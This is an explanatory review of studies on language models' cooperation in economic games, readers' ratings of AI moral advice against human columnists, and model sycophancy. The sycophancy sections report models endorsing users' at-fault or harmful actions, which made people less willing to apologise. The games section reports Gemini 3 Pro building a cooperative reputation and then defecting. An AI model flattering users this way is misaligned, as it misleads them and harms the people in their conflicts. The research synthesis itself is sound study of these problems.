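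Averaged over all ten games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, although one figure in the preprint labels these as prisoner's dilemma rates. The averages are a rough measure because it isn't obvious which choice in the bar game counts as cooperation.

Affonso tested no human players, so the comparison is with the published human averages of 37% to 38%. Ten of the 25 models cooperated at least 48% of the time, six cooperated 35% to 40% of the time, and nine 31% or less. The typical model in this set was about as cooperative as the human baseline, so anyone claiming that models cooperate more than people should specify which models.

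Affonso emphasises that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. Cooperation also varied with model size. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, the smaller Mini version 38.5% and the still smaller Nano version 15.1%. The table therefore compares each model with others of the same size class, from oldest to newest.

| Class of model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
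| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

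Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation still fell when models were compared within the same class, whether Mini or Nano. Affonso describes a 33-fold decline, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller class. He also warns that a business moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the rates in his own table imply that GPT-5 Mini cooperates about an eighth as often and defects slightly less than twice as often.

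OpenAI's full-size models show no steady trend in cooperation. GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as often as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.4 reversed most of that drop. Cooperation clearly rose among Google's Flash models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. This difference is probably not due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals (26% to 46% and 47% to 65%) do not overlap.

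### Whom the models cooperate with

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated or defected. The table gives both rates for five models, along with their cooperation rates in the first, ninth and tenth rounds. The models had been told that the tenth round would be the last.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
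|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The most cooperative models are conditional cooperators. Opus 4.6 opened every game by cooperating, almost always cooperated after its partner did, and almost never cooperated right after its partner defected. This strategy is close to tit-for-tat and protects the model from partners that always defect. Its 71.5% cooperation rate therefore depends on its partners, several of which were programs that defect often or always.

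Other models forgave more. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 18.3% of the time after a defection and DeepSeek-R1 22.8%. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). This pattern is hard to call kind or selfish, and a partner could exploit it by defecting.

Play in the last round, where defection goes unpunished, shows whether a model cooperates only to keep its partner cooperating. Affonso describes three patterns:

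- Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated between 56% and 59% of the time in round ten.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through most of the game and then defected every time in the last round.
- GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start.

According to Affonso's summary of earlier research, people cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The Claude models that kept cooperating did so in the final round about three to six times as often. This is the study's clearest case of models cooperating more than people, and it is a better comparison than the overall averages because the human players had also reached the last round of a repeated game.

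The reason is less clear. Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even at the end. But he accepts that they may just not apply the argument that the last round is different. Opus 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate in rounds nine and ten, which is consistent with either explanation. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden switch resembles the strategy of a calculating player who builds a reputation for cooperating and then exploits it. Economists have shown that this can be rational when the other player is unsure what kind of player it faces.

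### How far the comparison can be trusted

Affonso tested two groups of models with different designs, which affects comparisons between small and large models. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and fixed programs, with five repetitions of each pairing. Nine larger models played only the fixed programs, once each. A conditional cooperator scores higher when its opponents cooperate more, so differences in score between the groups may partly reflect their different opponents.

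Part of the gap in cooperation between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may come from differences in how their opponents played. In the rounds Affonso counted, Haiku's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time, and Opus's opponents 72%. Combining these shares with how often each model cooperated after cooperation and after defection gives overall cooperation rates of about 37% for Haiku and 68% for Opus. If Haiku had faced the same mix as Opus and kept its own response rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, and the gap would have shrunk from 32 percentage points to 17. This calculation probably overcorrects, because a model that cooperates less also gets less cooperation from programs such as tit-for-tat.

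The same problem affects the comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5 Mini, but the gap between them is too large for the opponents alone to explain. After its partner cooperated, GPT-5.4 cooperated 64.8% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so 10.5% of the time.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, whose four larger models have cooperation rates within three percentage points of each other. Rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's, so knowing that a model came from either company doesn't help much in predicting how it will play. When Affonso compared the wording of the models' explanations, only those from Anthropic's models clustered together.

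Cooperation was also a narrow trait, since highly cooperative models did not ask for a smaller share when they bargained over a sum of money. Models from different developers differed little in games that rewarded coordination or strategic calculation. Affonso infers that models learn strategic reasoning from text that all developers use, and pick up different attitudes to cooperation from each company's post-training. The results are consistent with this, but he did not compare any model before and after post-training.

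The study is a single-author preprint. Opus 4.6's average comes from 72 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 79%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's comes from 56 games. The reported number of games for the first design alone (54,560) is larger than the reported total (51,906), so one of the two must be wrong or refer to planned games. Affonso also did not vary the wording of the games at scale.

### Reasoning models

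Reasoning models often cooperate much less than other chat models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared each of four models that answer directly to a reasoning model from the same developer. Each model played each single-round game 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who received double. In the public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or put them into a pool that was doubled and split equally.

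| Direct model / reasoning counterpart | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 49.6% / 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47.3% / 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 48.8% / 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41.0% / 32.1% |

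GPT-4o split the money evenly in 99% of its dictator games, while o1 gave nothing in 16% of its games. People cooperate on average about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4o and the Claude and Gemini models that answer directly cooperated far more often than people, while o1, Gemini Flash Thinking and both DeepSeek models cooperated far less often.

Li and Shirado also tested how o1 affects a group by having different mixes of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. If three players contribute and one keeps its points, the three earn 150 each in that round and the free rider earns 250. If all four contribute, each earns 200. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups earned less the more o1 players they contained. Groups of four GPT-4o players gained an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players gained 740. These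 figures seem to be a group's total gain on top of its endowments, which could be at most 4,000.

GPT-4o's cooperation declined over the rounds when it played with o1, and declined faster when the group had more o1 players. Meanwhile, o1 contributed somewhat more when its partners did. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. Both models were therefore partly conditional cooperators, and they differed mainly in how much they cooperated at the start.

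Groups can also sustain cooperation by punishing free riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 human experiment in which players choose between a group with punishments and rewards and one without. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, chose a group and decided how much to contribute to its pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally among the group's members. Members of the group with punishments and rewards received another 20 tokens, each of which they could spend to add one token to another member's earnings or remove three.

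| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| People in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

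Every reasoning model contributed less than every direct model, but only Llama 3.3 contributed more than people. When people can punish free riders (players who contributed five tokens or fewer), they cooperate more than most models do. People also punished more than they rewarded, while all the models did the reverse.

The o3-mini results complicate the link between reasoning and selfishness. OpenAI lets users set how much reasoning o3-mini does, and its average contribution rose with each increase. At the high setting, about 66% of its players contributed 15 tokens or more and 30% contributed almost nothing. Players at this setting earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than at either lower setting, even though they contributed more on average.

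Affonso found almost no effect of reasoning in three pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found.

The disagreement extends to individual models. The table compares models that appear in more than one of the three studies.

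| Model | Li and Shirado: prisoner's dilemma / public goods game | Affonso: average of ten games | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% / 23% | 31.0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% / 0% | 36.6% | not tested |
| GPT-4o Mini | not tested | 50.3% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 19.9% | 94% |

Llama 3.3 is among the least cooperative models in Affonso's study and the most cooperative in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues'. The researchers may have used slightly different versions, but the games differ far more. Affonso's models faced many kinds of opponent, including constant defectors, while those in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study played copies of themselves and could usually be punished. A cooperation rate from either study reflects how a model played that game against those partners, and treating it as the model's general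 level of cooperation is risky.

### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

Li and Shirado suggest that post-training gives models such as GPT-4o a habit of cooperating, which careful reasoning overrides. They compare this with a 2012 experiment in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good, although later researchers have disputed how to interpret that result.

The researchers' best evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is an experiment on GPT-4o alone, which avoids comparing two separately trained models. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%. Since GPT-4o began at 96%, almost any disruption would have lowered the rate, and asking a chat model to reconsider may imply that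 its first answer was wrong. But random answers would have lowered cooperation only to about 50%, well above the 33% seen with 15 steps of reasoning.

Another possibility is that reasoning leads a model to treat the game as a puzzle with a correct answer, like the checkable problems on which developers train reasoning models. A prisoner's dilemma with its payoffs spelled out looks like a textbook exercise, where the standard solution is to defect. Defecting in that setting may not show how a model would act elsewhere, just as an economics student who writes "defect" in an exam has not shown that they would cheat a friend.

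One of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning fits this account. Li and Shirado gave the player no goal and described the best strategy as uncertain, but the last step GPT-4o listed was about ensuring self-interest, the goal that textbooks assume. When the instructions do give a goal, models tend to adopt it. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) told GPT-3.5 to play cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish characters, and its choices followed the descriptions to some extent, most clearly in the dictator game.

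The dictator results count against the idea that reasoning simply makes models selfish. The selfish choice in that game is to give nothing, which takes no calculation to find. Yet o1 gave 42% on average, even though its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 79 percentage points below GPT-4o's. The puzzle account doesn't easily explain this either, because giving nothing is also the textbook solution for a selfish dictator. Caution may explain part of the difference. A dictator knows exactly what a gift will cost, whereas a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may end up with nothing. Li and Shirado also told the models that the level of trust was uncertain, so a model that reasoned about the risk had a reason to defect even if it cared about its partner.

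o3-mini's rising contributions fit the puzzle account better than the reflex account. In the game with sanctions, each player earns 52 tokens if everyone cooperates fully and 40 if everyone free rides, so a player who thinks further ahead has more reason to contribute. More reasoning should then raise cooperation, whereas it would lower cooperation if it weakened a reflex. The evidence is thin, however, because o1-preview faced the same rewards and more than half of its players were free riders.

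Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a problem for both accounts. Of Li and Shirado's four pairs, only Claude's compares the same model with reasoning switched off and on, and Claude still cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas after reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3% without extended reasoning. Reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for defection. Whatever made Claude cooperate also shaped the reasoning it wrote before choosing, which suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model.

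## Ratings of moral advice

Studies of moral advice measure how readers judge a model's answers, whereas the games measure how much a model gives or how often it cooperates. A researcher collects one answer to a moral question from a person and one from a model, hides which is which, and asks readers to score the answers or pick the better one. An adviser gives up nothing, whatever it recommends, so a high rating measures something different from a large gift in the dictator game and does not by itself show that the model is kinder or wiser than the person.

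### Comparisons with human writers

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They used the 20 dilemmas that the column published between May and August 2023. The dilemmas involved, for example, a man who had kept a trust fund secret from his spouse, a woman who knew that her friend mistreated nannies, and a young couple who wondered whether climate change made it wrong to have children. This version of GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021, so its training data could not have included Appiah's answers.

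Readers may prefer a writer for style alone, so Terwiesch and Meincke told GPT-4 to copy Appiah's style. They showed it one of his replies and adjusted the instructions until its answers were similar in length and layout. GPT-4's median answer had 323 words and Appiah's had 322.

The raters were 100 people from Prolific (a website that pays members to complete surveys), 90 MBA students at the Wharton School, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some raters read one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). Others read both answers and chose the more useful one. The researchers did not tell the raters that a model had written some of the advice.

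| Raters | Appiah's mean score | GPT-4's mean score | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same. In the published version of the study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) pooled the groups and estimated that GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48), so any true gap is probably under half a point. Raters who saw both answers chose GPT-4's 57% of the time, but when each group was analyzed separately, only the Prolific participants' preference was statistically significant.

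The experts' judgments matter most because experts are the most likely to notice bad reasoning in well-written advice. Their 110 choices are too few to support a firm conclusion, since the published estimate is compatible with experts choosing GPT-4's answer anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time. Terwiesch and Meincke also recruited the panel mainly through personal contacts, and it included both clergy and academics who study ethics and decision-making. A larger panel of moral philosophers might judge differently.

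Appiah is far from a typical human adviser. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) instead used undergraduates as the human writers. They took ten scenarios from earlier work by Aharoni and others, half about harmful acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and half about breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, 68 students in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why it was or was not wrong. The researchers picked the best student answer to each scenario and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

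After exclusions, the raters were 286 US adults from a sample that matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could state no preference. Scores were the number of pairs in which a rater favoured GPT-4 minus the number in which the rater favoured the student, so they could range from −10 to 10.

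| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.0 |
| Rational | 2.4 |
| Rater agrees | 2.1 |
| Trustworthy | 1.5 |
| Virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fair | 1.1 |
| Better person | 1.1 |
| Compassionate | 0.0 |

Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for overall quality (r = 0.64). This number reflects how consistently raters favoured GPT-4, but is a poor measure of how strongly they favoured it. The median lead was 1.4 pairs out of ten, equivalent to a rater favouring GPT-4 in 5.7 pairs and the student in 4.3. GPT-4's lead was wider for harmful acts than for breaches of convention.

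Only seven raters suspected that a computer had written any of the passages. But after learning that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80% of raters identified it correctly in more than half of the pairs. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that people would do no better than chance.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with ordinary people and with the ethicist Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the two experiments. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo and by other participants. They rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them slightly more often. In the other, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and Appiah on 50 dilemmas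 from his column. GPT-4o's advice scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, with no significant difference on nuance.

GPT-4o was therefore rated higher than Appiah, whereas GPT-4 had only tied with him, but the studies asked raters different questions. Meincke and colleagues add that GPT-4o's training text covers part of the period when the columns in Dillion and colleagues' sample were published, so it may have included Appiah's own answers to some of these letters.

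The result also holds for columnists other than Appiah. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) drew 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. Readers judged ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

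### Style, length and the author's name

The main objection to these studies is that raters reward fluent writing. *Scientific Reports*, which published the study by Aharoni and colleagues, later published a reply making this argument, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025).

Several details of the original experiment fit this objection. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to keep its answers short. When asked how the computer's passages differed, 70% of raters mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4 outscored the students most on intelligence and rationality, which readers often infer from vocabulary, and did not outscore them on compassion. In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both condemn the robber for harming an innocent person to pay for drugs. The student writes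 about robbing a hard-working person to feed an addiction, while GPT-4 refers to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy".

Aharoni and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They kept the difference in length on purpose, because people who consult a chatbot get answers of its usual length. They also argued that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means and how good the reasoning is. They proposed repeating the experiment with passages of equal length, or with drawings instead of text.

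Terwiesch and Meincke's experiment matched length and layout, and GPT-4 had no lead in the scores. This fits the objection about style, but the experiment also replaced the student writer with a professional, so it is impossible to say how much of the lead disappeared because of style. Wording can also differ when length and layout match. According to The Decoder, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, and that this explained part of its advantage but not all of it.

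Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that he saw no reason to trust the average judgement of casual readers over Appiah's (*AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*). He said someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time, perhaps for good reasons. Terwiesch told the same magazine that a persuasive writer can convince readers that the advice is good.

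Averaging the scores creates another bias, which Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge. Advice that half the readers score 7 and half score 1 averages 4, below bland advice that everyone scores 5, though the controversial advice may be what changes someone's mind. Developers train chat models on human preferences, which probably discourages controversial answers, so a model may score well partly because it avoids saying anything that many readers would dislike.

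Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the advice. Meincke and colleagues tested this with 642 people, who each considered five dilemmas from the same 20. One group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group read both answers with the authors named and found GPT-4's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same answers without names and found GPT-4's more useful 53.7% of the time.

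Naming the authors therefore lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points, even though the texts were identical. The larger jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues point out, the question changed between the groups, from whose advice people would prefer to which advice was more useful. In *A moral Turing test*, people likewise agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, whatever the true source.

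On four dilemmas, fewer people chose the AI after reading its advice than before. These letters were less emotional than the others and covered topics such as beachgoers who reserve a spot with unattended belongings. Appiah gave clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. This is only an informal reading of four cases, but it suggests that readers value GPT-4 more for handling painful situations than for deciding what someone should do.

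### Approved advice, correct advice and moral conduct

A high rating shows that readers approved of the advice, but not that the advice is correct or that the adviser behaves morally.

In the case of the trust fund letter, readers may approve of the advice to tell the spouse because it is tactful and well argued. But whether the advice is correct depends on facts that the man's letter may leave out and on how much a promise of honesty weighs against a family's wish for privacy. No answer key exists for such questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts but could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about both general principles and particular cases. Some philosophers also doubt that moral expertise exists, so even a unanimous panel of experts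 might not settle whether advice is correct.

It is easier to show that some advice must be wrong. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers were well phrased, but at most one can be correct. A reader who sees only one answer cannot notice the contradiction, and the studies above showed each rater only one of the model's answers to each dilemma.

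Advice also differs from conduct, because a person can recommend generosity and practise little of it. In the dictator games, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 advised people to give away a far larger share than it gave away when it played. Readers who rate Appiah's advice likewise judge what he writes, without knowing how he treats people in his own life.

Giving advice is itself conduct, however, since it affects the person who asked and the other people in the story. Telling users what they want to hear may please them but harm a spouse, friend or flatmate who isn't in the conversation. The ratings above reflect that other person's interests only insofar as readers think of them.

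### How often models take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Most earlier work measured it by checking whether a model agrees with false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead examined whether models approve of what users have done. The study tested 11 chat models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

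The researchers used three sets of text. The first contains general requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. Some of these came from Howe and colleagues' study, in which readers had preferred ChatGPT's advice to the columnists'. The second contains posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The third contains single sentences, taken from another forum, in which people mention doing something harmful, deceptive or irresponsible.

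For each set, the researchers took the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the action and calculated the share that approved, called the endorsement rate.

| Text | Human endorsement | Models' average endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 47% higher than people |
| 2,000 posts whose authors the forum judged at fault | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
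| 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts | Not measured | 47% |

The "47% higher" seems to mean 47 percentage points, because the researchers label each model's result with its difference from the 39% human baseline. If so, the models endorsed the user's action in about 86% of the replies that took a side. If it means 47% more than 39%, the rate would be about 57%. *Science* published a later version of the study in March 2026, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives that version's overall figure as 49% more often than people.

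The general requests provide the best comparison because people and models answered the same questions. The human answers came from columnists and the most popular Reddit replies, which Cheng and colleagues say probably reflect American norms. These advisers are also strangers to the person asking. A friend might be gentler, so the models may flatter less when compared with the people users would otherwise consult.

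The 51% figure calls for more caution. For these posts, the researchers told each model to say only whether the author was at fault. A model that answered at random would find about half of the authors not at fault, so the average alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering authors or judging poorly. It does show that the models often disagreed with the forum. One author had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable".

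The 47% for harmful acts covers only the replies that took a side. The typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements (22%), so it explicitly approved in only about a tenth of all its replies. Cheng and colleagues also counted the neutral and implicit replies in other ways, and still found that models endorsed actions much more often than people did. Some of the approval is hard to defend. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Cheng describes a user who had kept someone waiting on a video call for 30 minutes for the fun of seeing them suffer. Some models called this hurtful, and others suggested that the user was setting a boundary.

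### What flattering advice does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether such replies change how people treat others. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person whom the Reddit forum had judged at fault. Half of the conditions used GPT-4o's original answer, which cleared this person, and the other half used a version that GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style to make the forum's criticisms. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

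Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The table compares the people who received the flattering reply with those who received the critical one.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right (1–7) | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
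| Willingness to make amends (1–7) | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of asking the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The effect on willingness to make amends was about a third as large in the live experiment, where people discussed their own lives, as when people imagined someone else's. The smaller figure is the better guide to ordinary use because the live experiment was more realistic. The researchers measured what people said they would do and did not check whether anyone apologised.

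Neither experiment included people who received no advice or a neutral reply. In the live experiment, the researchers told the critical model to treat the person's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most advisers would be. The gap may therefore exist partly because criticism made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who felt vindicated may have had good reason.

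Cheng and colleagues suggest that willingness may have dropped because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's view. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Lee told reporters that making the replies' delivery more neutral while keeping their content the same did not change the effect. The Decoder reports that the *Science* version covers 2,405 people and that the effect also persisted when the researchers told participants that an AI had written the reply.

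People who dislike the idea of taking moral advice from an AI can therefore still be influenced by it. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know models flatter them but do not realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

### Whether flattery explains the high ratings

The experiment with imagined conflicts comes close to testing whether flattery raises ratings, because both replies were in GPT-4o's style and fluent writing should not have favoured either. Participants rated the flattering reply about 0.6 points higher for quality, and those who discussed their own conflicts rated it about 0.5 points higher. GPT-4's advice was rated an estimated 0.11 points more useful than Appiah's. Even a small difference in how far each adviser took the letter writer's side could produce that gap.

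Participants also placed more moral trust in the flattering model, although it had contradicted the forum's verdict. If the forum was right about these conflicts, participants rated the worse advice higher and considered the model that gave it more moral. They described the flattering model as objective and fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that asking raters to reward impartial advice would not stop them from favoring flattery.

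GPT-4's reply to the man with the trust fund both flattered and criticised him. It suggested that he might have kept the secret because he wanted to be loved for himself and not for his money, although the only reason his letter gave was his family's advice to keep quiet. It praised him for leaning towards honesty, but it also told him that he had denied his spouse, a hard-working doctor, the chance to make an informed decision about how much to work.

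Flattery explains Aharoni and colleagues' results much less well than Terwiesch and Meincke's. Aharoni and colleagues' passages judged the conduct of a stranger, such as the robber, so there was no user to flatter. GPT-4 still got higher ratings, probably mainly because its writing was fluent and its reasons were well organised. Terwiesch and Meincke's raters imagined that they faced the dilemma themselves, which gave them a reason to like an answer that was kind to the letter writer. Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that GPT-4's strong ratings may come from training that rewards agreeable answers.

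Ratings seem to depend heavily on whether the rater is involved in the conflict. The Reddit users who judged the conflicts were ordinary readers with nothing at stake, and their most popular replies criticised the post's author. When Cheng and colleagues' participants took the author's place, they preferred the reply that cleared them. Developers who have people rate their own conversations are therefore likely to reward flattery more than developers who ask outsiders to rate the same replies.

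A sharper test would score how far each reply in the Ethicist studies sides with the letter writer, then check whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o keep their advantage when both advisers reach the same verdict. Until someone does this, the ratings are weak evidence that models are more moral than people. The endorsement rates are evidence of sycophancy, a vice that the inheritance claim predicts, and the models showed more of it than the human advisers did. Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably increased it already. Their results are for models available in mid-2025, and when the *Science* version appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

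## Questionnaires and moral dilemmas

Psychologists can ask a model to describe itself on a questionnaire, or give it an invented dilemma and record its choice. Both methods are cheap and let researchers compare models directly with people, but respondents give up nothing by choosing a generous answer over a selfish one.

### What a personality questionnaire measures

The most widely used questionnaires cover the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative feelings and emotional instability). One of them, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements that respondents rate on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", as *AI Psychometrics* describes. The score for a trait is the average of the answers about it. Agreeing that one is considerate raises the agreeableness score, for example,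 but some statements are reverse-coded, so agreeing that one starts quarrels lowers it.

Big Five scores predict many human behaviours and life outcomes, as Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, which makes them useful. But the scores record only what respondents say about themselves, and people tend to give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the concept to Edwards, who in the 1950s described how people claim desirable traits and reject undesirable ones.

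Psychologists detect the tendency with statements that sound admirable but are rarely true of anyone, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Someone who agrees with many of these is probably exaggerating in other answers too. If everyone exaggerated equally, a questionnaire would still rank people correctly, but some people exaggerate more than others. So a model that scores above the human average may behave better than people or merely describe itself more favourably, and the questionnaire can't distinguish the two.

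### Models that describe themselves favourably

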